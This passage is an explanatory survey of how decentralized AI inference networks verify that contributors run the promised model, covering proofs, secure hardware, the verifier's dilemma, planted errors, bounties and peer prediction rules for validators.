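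Another version compares compressed activations. In tests, it detected 4-bit copies from two text tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than existing methods such as TOPLOC, but it can't identify which model wrote the text either.

Both versions become less sensitive when a network accepts many kinds of hardware, because honest results vary more. The seeded check also needs the contributor to cooperate by using a shared seed. Without one, a user can check only requests for which the model always picks the top-scoring token, and a cheat can run the genuine model only on those.

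### When the checker sees only text

Checks on activations or seeds require a copy of the model and some information from the provider, and customers of commercial services often have neither. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish text written by 8-bit copies of models from text written by the originals, but the classifiers did no better than chance. A statistical comparison of batches of answers failed when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed model.

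A newer method does better when the auditor has a copy of the promised model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which can shift the measurements for a whole batch, so the method corrects for that shift before counting the answers that still look odd. In simulated audits of 200 requests, with a substitute answering 10% of them, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, while two older tests adapted to the same conditions detected nothing.

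In one of the 16 settings, the substitute was the previous release of the same model. *API-TAIL* never detected it when it wrote 10% of the answers, and detected it only 7% of the time when it wrote a quarter of them. The false-alarm rate for honest services was at most 6.9%. A service with that rate would face three or four false accusations a year under weekly audits.

An audit can flag the right model because its settings have changed. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different model 78% of the time and a small change in randomness 8% of the time, but it flagged the right model 61% of the time when someone had changed how much reasoning it did before answering. A customer can reasonably switch providers on such evidence, but a network that slashed deposits on it would punish many honest contributors.

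### Mathematical proofs and secure hardware

A cryptographic proof lets anyone confirm that a specified calculation produced an answer, without repeating the calculation or trusting whoever ran it. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the model's weights secret. Producing these proofs takes a lot of computation, though far less than it used to.

Older estimates were also too pessimistic. Ong and colleagues calculated that zkLLM, a 2024 system, would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). They treated the time to prove one run as the time to prove a single token. *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 picoseconds per parameter per token, or about 13 minutes for the whole answer.

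*Sable*'s own system takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter to prove each token from a 32-billion-parameter model, partly because it ran on faster hardware. At that rate, proving a 1,000-token text takes 15 to 24 seconds. The system doesn't keep the model secret, but FlashProve, another recent system, does, with a similar proving time per active parameter.

Running a model with a proof is still much slower than running it without one. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), published systems need 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per text token, and the two that give a baseline are 10 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary inference. If a network required proofs for a random 1% of answers, its total computing cost would rise to between 1.1 and 11 times what it is without proofs.

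*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster but less certain way to check inference. The contributor seals a record of the model's intermediate values and later reveals a randomly selected path through it. For a 7-billion-parameter model, sealing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. The new method's proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes. The method works only if a substitute model's intermediate values differ recognizably from the original's.

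Secure hardware avoids most of the extra computation. The processor isolates a program from the rest of the machine and signs a statement of which software it loaded. If that software checks the model file, a user can confirm which model is running. Measured slowdowns vary with the equipment and setup. On Nvidia's H100 processor, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4% to 8% drop in output, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found 21% to 30% longer response times. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a drop in output of 1% to 3% with careful configuration and 30% to 40% with standard settings. Their company, Confidential.ai, works in confidential computing.

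The user now has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the contributor. In an open network, an anonymous contributor keeps the machine at home or in a rented rack, so the chip has to withstand tampering by its owner. Contributors with older or consumer graphics cards may not be able to take part.

| Method | Extra cost to the contributor | Work for the checker | What the checker relies on |
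|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition (EigenAI) | about 2% slower | a full run on the same type of processor | identical software and honest verifiers |
| Activation records (TOPLOC) | 0.26 ms per text token | one pass through the model | suitable error limits and an honest validator |
| Seeded comparison | none | one pass through the model | a shared seed, suitable limits and an honest validator |
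| Cryptographic proof | 10 to 1,000 times ordinary inference | milliseconds to seconds | the mathematics of the proof |
| Secure hardware | roughly 1% to 40% | checking a signature | the manufacturer and a chip its owner can't break |

### What the checks leave open

A failed check may have an innocent cause. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault at the AI company Anthropic that degraded its models' answers for weeks before anyone found it. A contributor with a similar fault would fail an audit, and a network that slashes automatically would punish the contributor as if it had cheated.

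An answer can pass a check on which model produced it and still be bad. *PolyLink* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that scores the answers themselves. A small model rates how well each answer fits its question, and a large model occasionally grades one from 1 to 5. This can penalize a bad answer from the right model, but it can also let a cheaper model pass if its answers look good enough. Validators also receive whatever a contributor loses to a low score, so they can earn more by agreeing to mark everyone down.

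A verified run doesn't show that anyone wanted the answer. A contributor can send requests to itself, run the promised model on them and collect valid receipts. If the network pays new tokens for each verified answer, the contributor can profit without cheating on the inference, as long as the tokens are worth more than it spends on computing and any fees it can't recover.

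## Why verifiers may skip the checking

The checks described so far deter cheating only if someone runs them. A verifier, meaning anyone who checks other people's work (including Bittensor's validators), pays for hardware and electricity. When nearly everyone is honest, checking almost never uncovers cheating, so a verifier can save money by reporting that the work is correct without checking it. If enough verifiers do this, cheating becomes profitable again. Loi Luu and colleagues named this problem the verifier's dilemma in 2015.

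### The dilemma as a game

Suppose a contributor earns 1 cent per answer and can save 0.25 cents by running a smaller model. Checking an answer costs a verifier 0.6 cents. If the verifier catches a fake, the contributor loses $1 of its deposit and the verifier receives half of that as a bounty. The table shows each party's gain or loss in cents, with the contributor's given relative to working honestly.

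| | Contributor is honest | Contributor cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier checks | verifier −0.6, contributor 0 | verifier +49.4, contributor −99.75 |
| Verifier skips | verifier 0, contributor 0 | verifier 0, contributor +0.25 |

In every cell, either the verifier or the contributor would do better by changing. If the contributor is always honest, the verifier saves money by skipping the check. If the verifier always skips, the contributor gains by cheating, which makes checking worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side chooses at random, with odds that leave the other nothing to gain by changing. The verifier is indifferent when the chance of a fake times 50 cents equals 0.6 cents, so the contributor cheats on 1.2% of answers. The contributor is indifferent when the chance of a check times 100 cents equals 0.25 cents, so the verifier checks only one answer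 in 400 and nearly all of the fakes get through.

In general, the cheating rate is the cost of a check divided by the bounty, and the checking rate is the saving from cheating divided by the penalty. Raising the penalty but not the bounty therefore leads to less checking and just as much cheating. Doubling the penalty to $2 would halve the checking rate to one in 800, and 1.2% of the answers would still be fake.

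The earlier deposit calculations took the audit rate as given. A guaranteed 1% audit rate would stop cheating in this example, because the average penalty of one cent per fake exceeds the saving. But volunteers would not keep auditing at that rate, because they would find no fakes. Alves and colleagues also take the probability of a challenge to an EigenAI answer as given, although it depends on whether checking pays.

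The dilemma is weaker when a false answer would hurt the verifier. *opML* (2024), a proposal for running models off a blockchain and settling disputes on it, adds the verifier's loss to the bounty in the formula. If a false ruling would cost a bettor $10,000, the equilibrium cheating rate falls below one in a million. The dilemma is worst for cheap, routine requests, where a slightly worse answer does little harm to anyone.

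Adding verifiers doesn't solve this problem. With ten verifiers, the chance that at least one checks must still be one in 400 to leave the contributor indifferent between cheating and working honestly, so each verifier checks only about one answer in 4,000. *Games in Public Announcement* (2024) also finds equilibria in which some verifiers never check and rely on the rest. In a related model, Mamageishvili and Felten's *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023) finds that the smallest workable number of verifiers gives the lowest risk of failure.

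*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proves that no payment rule can make honesty by both contributors and verifiers a stable outcome if verifiers report only "success" or "fail", honest work always passes, and checking costs something. When every contributor is honest, a verifier who skips the check sends the same report and receives the same pay as one who does it. Planted errors avoid this result by ensuring that some answers are wrong even when every contributor is honest.

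### Planted errors and attention tests

Let p be the share of a verifier's answers that contain a planted error, and G the penalty for missing one. Skipping a check saves its cost, V, but loses p·G on average. Checking therefore pays if

G > V/p

The penalty for missing a planted error must grow in proportion to 1/p, where p is the share of answers with planted errors. If each check costs 0.6 cents, the penalty must exceed $6 with one planted error per 1,000 answers and $60 with one per 10,000. A reward for finding the error would have to exceed the same amount. A sufficient penalty or reward gives the verifier reason to check every answer it receives, so a network that can afford to audit only 1% of answers should send verifiers only that 1%, with the planted errors included.

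The idea comes from Truebit, a system that lets programs on the Ethereum blockchain outsource heavy computations. Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner describe it in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019). The contributor prepares a right and a wrong solution and publishes a hash of each. In an average of one in 1,000 tasks, chosen at random, the contributor must present the wrong one. A verifier who objects wins a jackpot, and the customer still gets the right solution.

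A company or subnet owner that plants the errors knows where they are and could tip off a favored verifier, who would collect the rewards without checking anything else. Truebit avoids relying on a trusted planter. It combines a secret number, which the contributor committed to in advance, with the hash of the block after the contributor's submission. The contributor can't predict the block, and verifiers don't learn the secret number until they have decided whether to object.

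The contributor still learns the result before the verifiers do, and Teutsch and Reitwießner expect the contributor to challenge its own forced error and claim the jackpot. If two parties challenge, each receives half, so the jackpot in the example would have to exceed $12 instead of $6. With three challengers, each receives a quarter, and the share halves again with each additional challenger. These shrinking shares discourage people from claiming under several names, but Koch and Reitwießner (2018) acknowledge in *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* that they also make the income from verifying very hard to predict. Verification is also expensive. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated that customers would have to pay a tax of 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the computation itself.

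Planted errors only test whether verifiers notice that kind of error. A verifier could catch planted gibberish with a program that uses little compute and still miss answers from a slightly smaller model. Zhao and colleagues add that planted errors motivate lazy verifiers to check but don't stop malicious ones from lying about real answers. Their own design combines planted errors with peer prediction, which pays each verifier according to how its reports relate to those of other verifiers.

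A network can also test verifiers' attention without planting anything. In *opML*, the contributor first publishes only a hash of its answer. Each verifier runs the model and hashes the answer together with its own address. If this hash falls below a threshold, the verifier must respond or lose G. A verifier who hasn't run the model can't tell when a response is due. The condition is again G > V/p, where p is now the chance of having to respond.

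In *opML*'s example, one inference costs $0.001, verifiers must respond to 0.1% of requests, and the penalty is $1. Responding and keeping the deposit locked then cost $0.002 per request. That is twice the cost of the inference, although *opML* calls it very low, and each verifier also has to run the model. The method also requires honest operators' computers to produce identical text.

Neither test ensures that different people do the checking, because an operator can run the computation once and use the result for many registered identities. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for optimistic rollups, which process transactions outside a blockchain and accept each result unless someone challenges it in time. If running a node costs c, each extra identity costs d, and the total reward doesn't shrink as identities join, an equilibrium with one identity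 per operator can support at most 1 + 2d/c operators. When identities are cheap, existing operators register more of them, and newcomers have little reason to run a node.

For Arbitrum One, a large rollup, the measured value of d is $0.91 an hour, which supports only two independent operators. Requiring a longer proof from each identity would raise the limit to 29, but at a higher cost to everyone. Shrinking the total reward once registrations pass a target would raise the limit to 30 at the original cost.

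### Bounties paid from the cheater's deposit

Many designs use a cheater's deposit to pay the verifier who exposes the cheating. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) shows how a contributor can get this money back. The contributor submits a false result and keeps the gain if nobody notices. If an independent verifier objects, the contributor files a second challenge from another account it controls and loses that dispute first, so the bounty goes to the second account.

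If the network pays a share α of the penalty as a bounty, the contributor's real loss is only 1 − α of the penalty. The one-round condition for the deposit then becomes

c·a·S·(1 − α) ≥ D

A network that pays out half of the penalty needs twice the deposit of one that pays out none, and a network that pays out 99% needs 100 times as much. If a network pays out the whole penalty, no deposit is large enough. Paying out the penalty also harms honest verifiers, who do the work and then lose the race for the bounty.

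The contributor may not even need a second account. Lee describes an auction in which the contributor sells verifiers the right to win the dispute first. Suppose the bounty is $100 and nine verifiers value it at between $95 and $100. If the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, then on average the contributor recovers $99 and the winner gains 50 cents. Lee's condition for verifiers to take part compares the winner's gain with the cost of bidding. But each verifier wins only one time in nine, so bidding is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 5.6 cents.

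Burning part of the penalty, or sending it to a fund the contributor can't draw on, sets a minimum on what the contributor loses. Truebit pays challengers at most half of the deposit. According to Lee, most rollups pay out nearly all of it, while Arbitrum guarantees the winner only 1%, though its governing body can award more. But a small bounty brings back the verifier's dilemma. If the verifier in the first example received 1% of the $1 penalty, checking would pay only if at least 60% of answers were fake. A large enough deposit solves both problems, because most of it can be burned and the rest is still a good bounty, but it ties up more capital.

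Lee also proposes keeping challenges sealed until a deadline. The contributor then couldn't wait to see whether anyone had caught a false answer before challenging it from its second account. It would have to challenge every false answer, including those that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

Under EigenAI's rules, challengers and committee members share part of the slashed stake, in proportions that a governance process will set. Alves and colleagues say that the rest may be burned or go to a treasury. Their deterrence formula counts the whole slashed amount as the contributor's loss.

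### Who decides a dispute

In Truebit and *opML*, the blockchain settles disputes. The two sides narrow down the disputed part of the computation in rounds until a single step remains, which the blockchain can execute. If each round halves the disputed part, a computation of a trillion steps takes about 40 rounds. One honest challenger can therefore win against any number of opponents. *opML* calculates that if each of ten verifiers has a 50% chance of being malicious, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is honest, but that verifier must have checked the answer to dispute it.

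EigenAI relies instead on its committee's two-thirds vote. The verification network, EigenVerify, draws the members at random, with better odds for verifiers who have more stake. Alves and colleagues write that a single honest verifier is enough to detect fraud, but more than a third of the committee must vote against a false answer to overturn it.

The rule makes it easier for dishonest committee members to get an honest contributor slashed than to protect a dishonest one. Suppose holders of 25% of the stake are dishonest and the network draws 30 members at random. Dishonest members need 11 seats to get an honest contributor slashed, which happens in about 11% of draws. They need 20 seats to protect a contributor who gave a false answer, which happens in about two draws in a million. A larger committee would reduce the first risk. Alves and colleagues describe the committee as representing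 a supermajority of the stake in one place and as small in another.

The paper's security argument assumes that honest participants hold at least two thirds of the stake, so it does not cover laziness or vote buying. Committee members also receive part of the stake they slash, so a member may gain by voting "no match" without running the model. Secure hardware could prevent this if the chip signed the comparison result, but the paper mainly uses it to control who can decrypt the request.

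### Slashing verifiers who disagree

Some networks try to keep verifiers careful by penalizing those who disagree with the majority. In PolyLink, which scores answers for quality, a contract slashes any validator whose score is too far from the validators' median score.

Suppose a contributor whose answers usually earn 4 out of 5 switches to a cheap model, and its answers now deserve a 2. Two of five validators read the answers and report 2, while the other three enter the usual 4 without reading them. The median is 4, so if scores may differ from it by at most one point, the contract slashes the two validators who read the answers. If each slash takes 10% of their remaining stake, ten such rounds would leave them with 35% of their original stake.

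Liu and colleagues prove that a persistently dishonest PolyLink validator eventually loses its whole stake. They assume that fewer than a third of validators are malicious and that the rest score honestly, which keeps the median close to the truth. In their conclusion, they concede that malicious validators may exceed one third in practice. Their proof also doesn't cover validators who simply guess the usual score. Guessing takes the least effort and goes unpunished as long as quality stays the same or most other validators guess too.

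*VeriLLM* (2025), another inference design, slashes all verifiers who disagree with the accepted result. Its proof requires the share of honest verifiers to exceed 1/(2(1 − μ)²), where μ is the chance that an honest run falls outside the permitted rounding error. If μ is 5%, more than 55% must be honest. Even if 70% are honest, the second round needs 85 verifiers under the paper's formula to guarantee a 99% chance of a correct verdict.

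*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to judgments. Programs, language models and people vote on whether each step in a model's written reasoning is sound, and a vote counts as incorrect if it differs from the consensus. For human auditors, the paper assumes that 10% always vote wrongly and that the rest err 30% of the time, independently of one another. A step passes if at least four of five auditors approve it. Huang and colleagues report that a sound step passes 84.7% of the time, but their formula gives 39%, because each vote has only a 63% chance of being right.

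When a step is sound, an auditor can earn more by rejecting it unread than by checking it accurately. An auditor earns 6 units for agreeing with the consensus verdict and, at the highest slashing rate, loses 8 units in half of the cases where it disagrees. Huang and colleagues calculate that honest auditors gain 3 units per step and malicious ones lose 4, but they assume that every correct vote agrees with the verdict and every malicious vote disagrees. On a sound step, an auditor who never makes a mistake would match the verdict only 53% of the time and earn 1.3 units, while one who rejects everything unread would match it 84% of the time and earn 4.4. This happens even though 90% of the auditors are honest, because honest auditors make mistakes and the threshold for approval is high.

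### What has triggered slashing so far

Documented cases of slashing in inference and restaking networks are hard to find, though some may have occurred. The Defiant's *EigenLayer Activates Mainnet Slashing on April 17* (2025) reports that EigenLayer switched on slashing for real funds on that date, when it had more than 190 services. The first users named in EigenCloud's *Slashing Goes Live on Mainnet* were LayerZero, which carries messages between blockchains, and a network that provides access to blockchain data. Neither sells model outputs. PolyLink's contracts ran on a test network, where tokens have no real value.

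Ordinary blockchains have a longer record. Helius, an infrastructure company, says automatic slashing is rare across blockchains and the penalties are usually minor. In September 2025, Ethereum slashed 39 validators that used SSV Network, a service that splits a validator's key among several operators. Cryptonewz (2025) reported that SSV's founder, Alon Muroch, blamed the operators' infrastructure and linked one group of penalties to routine maintenance at the staking company Ankr. The account describes an accident rather than an attack, though Muroch had an interest in clearing SSV's own software.

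Ethereum slashes validators for signing contradictory statements, which anyone can easily prove by showing the two signatures. If accidents can trigger penalties under a rule this clear, they are likely to do so in inference networks too, where faulty memory or a software update can change an answer.

Accidents can also affect many deposits at once, because operators share software and cloud providers. Zhang, Cho and Marmolejo-Cossío (2026) modeled this with synthetic data in *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking*. In their most correlated scenario, letting the same tokens back more services multiplied rewards by 2.5 but average losses in the worst 1% of cases by 3.8. EigenLayer's current rules avoid this reuse by letting operators assign each portion of their stake to a single service, and only that service can slash it. A shared fault can still trigger penalties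 at several services at once.

Few penalties could mean that deposits deter cheating, but they could also mean that nobody is checking. In the game at the start of this section, 100,000 answers would include 1,200 fakes, and verifiers would catch three of them. A network could tell the difference by planting errors and publishing the share its verifiers find.

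## Paying for honest judgments when no answer is known

A network can plant errors only in tasks where wrong answers can be identified. When validators judge whether a story is good, there is no answer key, so the network can only compare their reports. Peer prediction rules pay each validator based on this comparison, and their designers look for a formula under which careful, honest reports earn the most.

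Suppose 80% of contributors' outputs are good. Two judges rate each output "good" or "bad" without consulting each other. A judge who reads an output is right 90% of the time, and the two judges' errors are independent.

### Paying for agreement

The simplest rule, called output agreement, pays each judge one unit when the two reports match. Honest judges match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, so they earn 0.82 on average. Two judges who always say "good" without reading match every time and earn 1. Neither gains by changing alone, because a judge who starts reading will say "good" only 74% of the time and lose the payment the other 26%. This is called an uninformative equilibrium.

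Slashing makes the problem worse. If a judge loses one unit of its deposit for each mismatch, honest judges earn 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 on average, while judges who always say "good" still earn 1. PolyLink's penalty for scores far from the median has this weakness. Bittensor also uses a formula that depends on validators' stake to pay them more for agreeing with one another.

Judges who are paid for agreeing can have a reason to lie even if nobody coordinates. Suppose that 95% of outputs are good. A judge who finds an output bad should still expect the other judge to say "good" 64% of the time, so reporting "good" pays better. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) point out in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that rewarding agreement can't produce honest reports from people who expect to be in the minority.

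Some blockchain applications have for years required deposits and rewarded agreement. In a token-curated registry, a public list of recommended items, token holders stake on accepting or rejecting each new item, and the winning side takes the losing side's tokens. Ito and Tanaka (2019), in *Token-Curated Registry with Citation Graph*, argue that this invites collusion and discourages voting, since an honest voter can lose money. They replace the stakes with newly issued tokens, which they distribute using a peer prediction rule. Their design rules out Sybil attacks only by assuming that each user corresponds to exactly one item on the list.

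### Betting on another judge's report

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005. Their rule treats each report as a bet on what another judge will say. The network must know the statistics of the task, here the 80% and the 90%. It can then calculate the probability that the other judge will say "good", which is 87.8% if the first judge finds the output good and 34.6% if the first judge finds it bad.

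When a judge reports "good", the network enters the 87.8% forecast on the judge's behalf. It then pays according to a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters do best on average by giving their true probability. The Brier rule, for example, pays 1 − 2(1 − q)² if the other judge says "good" and 1 − 2q² if the other judge says "bad", where q is the forecast probability of "good". If the other judge is honest, a judge who finds an output bad earns 0.55 on average by reporting "bad" and loses 0.02 on average by reporting "good". Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays an average of 0.72.

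Other equilibria pay more than honesty. Two judges who always say "good" earn 0.97 each, and two who always say "bad" earn 0.76 each, even though four out of five outputs are good. Kong and colleagues prove that when there are two possible answers, carefully choosing the scoring rule and slightly changing the mechanism can make honesty pay more than any other equilibrium. The network still needs the statistics in advance, and they shift whenever contributors change their models or users change their requests.

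The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids that requirement by asking each judge for a verdict and a prediction of how the other judges will vote. It rewards verdicts that turn out to be more common than the judges predicted. Suppose a large crowd of judges like those in the example reviews a bad output. 90% of them would vote "bad", but their predictions of that share would average only about 55% (using the geometric mean, as Prelec's rule does), so "bad" would earn a bonus.

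Kong and colleagues say the guarantee holds only for an infinite number of judges. A later version works for small groups, but *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) notes that this version gives the highest possible reward to judges who all give the same answer every time.

### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh's own rule compares reports across many tasks. The network picks an output that both judges have rated and gives them a point if their reports match. It then takes the first judge's report on another output and the second judge's report on a third, and subtracts a point if those two match. Judges don't know in advance which outputs the network will use to add a point and which to subtract one.

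Honest judges match on the shared output 82% of the time. On two different outputs they match only by chance, which happens in 0.74² + 0.26² = 61.52% of cases because each says "good" 74% of the time. Their average score is the difference, 0.2048. Two judges who always say "good" match every time on both shared and different outputs, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Two judges who toss separate coins also score 0 on average.

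If g is the share of good outputs and p is each judge's accuracy, honest judges score

2(2p − 1)² × g(1 − g)

(Dasgupta and Ghosh's published version of this expression omits the factor of 2.) The network can multiply the scores by any amount to cover the judges' effort. If reading an output costs 0.6 cents, a point must be worth at least 2.9 cents. But the score shrinks as bad outputs become rare. If 99% of outputs are good, honest judges score 0.0127, and a point must be worth 47 cents. A judge would then gain or lose up to 47 cents on a single output to earn an average of 0.6 cents.

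Dasgupta and Ghosh proved their result for two possible answers. It can fail for grades from 1 to 5, because a judge who would give an essay a 1 can expect the other judge to give it a 1 or a 2. The judges could then match more often by reporting a 1 for every essay that deserves either grade.

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, solve this with a rule called correlated agreement. For each pair of answers i and j, the network calculates

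Δ(i, j) = P(i and j on the same output) − P(i) × P(j)

The network treats two answers as a match if Δ is positive, meaning that they occur together more often than they would by chance. A 1 and a 2 would then count as agreement, so the judges gain nothing by merging them. In the two-answer example, Δ is 0.1024 for two "good" or two "bad" reports and −0.1024 for mixed ones. Honest judges earn the sum of the positive entries, again 0.2048.

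Shnayder and colleagues prove that no joint strategy based on these signals pays more than honesty, and that judges who don't look at the work earn zero on average. But other strategies can pay as much as honesty. If "ape" and "monkey" correlate with exactly the same answers, a judge has no financial reason to distinguish them.

They checked how often these conditions hold in 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses gave one another on 104 questions. The condition for the simpler rule held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. For roughly half of all questions, no two grades had the same pattern of correlations, so correlated agreement could distinguish all the grades. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) applies the rule to people who jointly train a model. Decentralized training networks face a similar problem, since the operator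 may have no reliable labels to test contributions against.

In *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) explain that such different rules work because each can be understood as paying for mutual information, a measure of how much one judge's reports reveal about the other's. A judge who changes its reports without using any new information can lower this measure but not raise it. In the example, the honest reports share 0.19 bits of information per output, while constant reports share none, however often they agree.

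### A coin flip that pays better than reading

All of these results depend on judges using only their opinion of the work. In practice, they can also use other things they see, such as the length of an answer or the first letter of the prompt. Suppose both judges say "good" when the prompt has an even number of characters and "bad" otherwise. They match on every shared output and on half of the pairs of different outputs, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than twice what honest judges score.

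| What both judges do | Plain agreement | Brier bets | Subtracting chance agreement | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and report honestly | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.205 | 0.19 |
| Always say "good" | 1 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Report whether the prompt length is even | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 |

Better judges wouldn't solve this, because even judges who never make a mistake score only 2g(1 − g), where g is the share of outputs that are good. That score is 0.32 when 80% of outputs are good, and it can't exceed 0.5. The shared feature also takes almost no effort to read, so its advantage is larger once the judges' effort counts.

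Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem affects every rule that uses only the judges' reports and doesn't depend on knowing the statistics of the task. For each such rule, there are settings in which all judges earn more by reporting a shared signal that takes little effort to obtain than by doing the work. The reports don't show whether the judges did the work, so the rule can't reliably pay more when they did. Judges can create such a signal by hashing the item's description, as the paper points out, and a validator could do this with one line of code.

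A single judge can't profit by switching to reports based on prompt length, because if everyone else is honest, those reports match only by chance and score 0. But even a small group can make the switch profitable. Suppose the network pairs judges at random and pays 5.9 cents per point, twice the minimum in the earlier example. An honest judge among honest judges then makes a profit of 0.6 cents per output. If 15% of judges use prompt length, they earn as much as the honest ones. Above 15%, they earn more, and each judge who switches makes switching more attractive to the rest. One operator who controls enough validators could start this without persuading anyone else.

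### What paid workers did

These calculations show which behavior pays, but people may not discover it. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment with a peer prediction mechanism. Workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, played a repeated game in real time. Each worker received a private signal and reported it. Some workers earned peer prediction payments, and others received flat pay. The mechanism used the exact statistics of the signals, which is the most favorable condition for Miller's rule.

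Workers paid by peer prediction coordinated on uninformative reports, while workers with flat pay told the truth more often. Kong and colleagues caution that reporting the signal took hardly any effort, and that the experimenters showed workers the payoffs without telling them that honesty was an equilibrium. So the experiment is strong evidence that people can learn to exploit such payments, but weaker evidence about whether the payments would make lazy people work. Flat pay would presumably do worse if getting the signal took ten minutes of reading.

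Other tests had better results. In a 2014 study by Boi Faltings, Pearl Pu and Bao Duy Tran, uninformative equilibria did not appear to be a problem. Shnayder and colleagues note that workers in that study could choose among many possible answers, which makes it harder to agree on one without talking. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown cite that study and two others, from 2011 and 2012, as cases in which people reported truthfully.

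Validators in a token network are more like the workers who coordinated than the ones who didn't. They face the same rule for months, can see what others earn, and often run software that can try out strategies automatically. Shnayder and colleagues simulated agents that gradually copy whatever pays best, and found that honesty was more stable under rules that pay more for it than for other strategies. Those simulations are less reassuring where reporting a low-effort shared signal pays more than honesty.

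### Checking a few judgments against a trusted one

Dasgupta and Ghosh considered random checks against known answers very wasteful at the scale needed, though they left out the formal argument. In their alternative, a form of peer prediction, honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium if there is any chance that one judge of each task is honest and more accurate than a coin toss, even if the network doesn't know which judge that is. But their model assumes that judges who make no effort have no shared signal to report. If many judges coordinated by using prompt length as that signal, a few honest judges would change little.

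Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown reach the opposite conclusion about checks. They compare two ways to use a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant who regrades a few peer-graded essays. The simple method pays judges based on their agreement with the evaluator when their work is checked, and a flat amount otherwise. The hybrid method replaces the flat amount with a peer prediction payment. They prove that, under mild conditions, the simple method needs no more checks than the hybrid method does with any peer prediction rule they survey that doesn't require known statistics.

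Paying judges for agreeing with each other can greatly increase the share of outputs a network must check. Suppose a point is worth $1, reading an output costs 0.6 cents, and the trusted evaluator is never wrong. The network scores a checked report by Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction rule, with the evaluator in place of the second judge. An honest judge then averages 25.6 cents on a checked output, and a judge who reports prompt length averages zero. If the network pays only for checked reports, checking 2.3% of outputs is enough to make reading worthwhile, whatever the other judges do. If it also pays $1 a point for peer agreement on unchecked outputs, it must check about 55% of outputs before honest judges earn as much as a group that reports prompt length. The share is higher because the peer payments reward the group for giving matching reports.

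Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that a peer grading system of this simple kind also worked well over three years of a large course.

Their proof counts only the checks and treats rewards as free, which is reasonable for course marks but not for tokens. A token network's designers would have to weigh the cost of checks against the cost of larger rewards and decide whose judgment to trust. A subnet owner could grade the sample or appoint a panel, but the network's honesty would then depend on those people.

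To get more use from a small number of trusted judgments, Luca de Alfaro and colleagues arrange the judges in layers. Trusted evaluators check the top layer, whose reports serve as the standard for the next layer, and so on down. In this design, honesty is the only equilibrium if the top layer has enough incentive to be honest and every judge knows which layer it belongs to.

### Judges that run the same model

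In a decentralized model network, many of the judges are language models. Two validators that run the same model with the same instructions and settings tend to make the same mistakes, which violates the assumption that their errors are independent.

Shared mistakes raise the judges' pay. If both judges use a model that is right 90% of the time and always reach the same verdict, they match on every output they both judge and by chance on 61.52% of the others. Their score is 0.385, nearly double that of two equally accurate judges whose errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of r, the score is 0.205 + 0.18r.

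A judge who could be more accurate than the model has little reason to stop using it. Someone who reads every output and never makes a mistake scores only 0.256 when paired with the model, a third less than a second copy of the model would. If both judges use a worse model that is right only 70% of the time, they score even higher, at 0.471, because its verdicts on different outputs match less often by chance.

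Unlike the prompt-length strategy, this doesn't require a coordinated group. A judge who joins even a small group that shares a model scores higher than an equally accurate independent judge. The judges don't have to intend any harm and may have just picked the most popular model. If a Bittensor subnet owner's scoring code calls a particular model to grade answers, validators who follow it share errors by design. Using slightly different versions of a model may not help much, since their outputs can be nearly identical.

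If a judge can see another's honest report and copy it, the same arithmetic gives the pair a score of 0.385, and the copier saves the effort of reading. Peer prediction therefore needs reports to stay secret until all of them are in. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (Kong, Ma and Wu, 2019) describes a market that keeps them secret without a trusted operator. In its example, a company buys labels for medical images from several hospitals. The hospitals jointly compute the payment with a cryptographic method that reveals no hospital's labels to the others, and a program on a blockchain exchanges the labels for money. This prevents copying but not shared errors, since two hospitals that use the same diagnostic software would still agree on its mistakes.

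### Similar tasks and neutral judges

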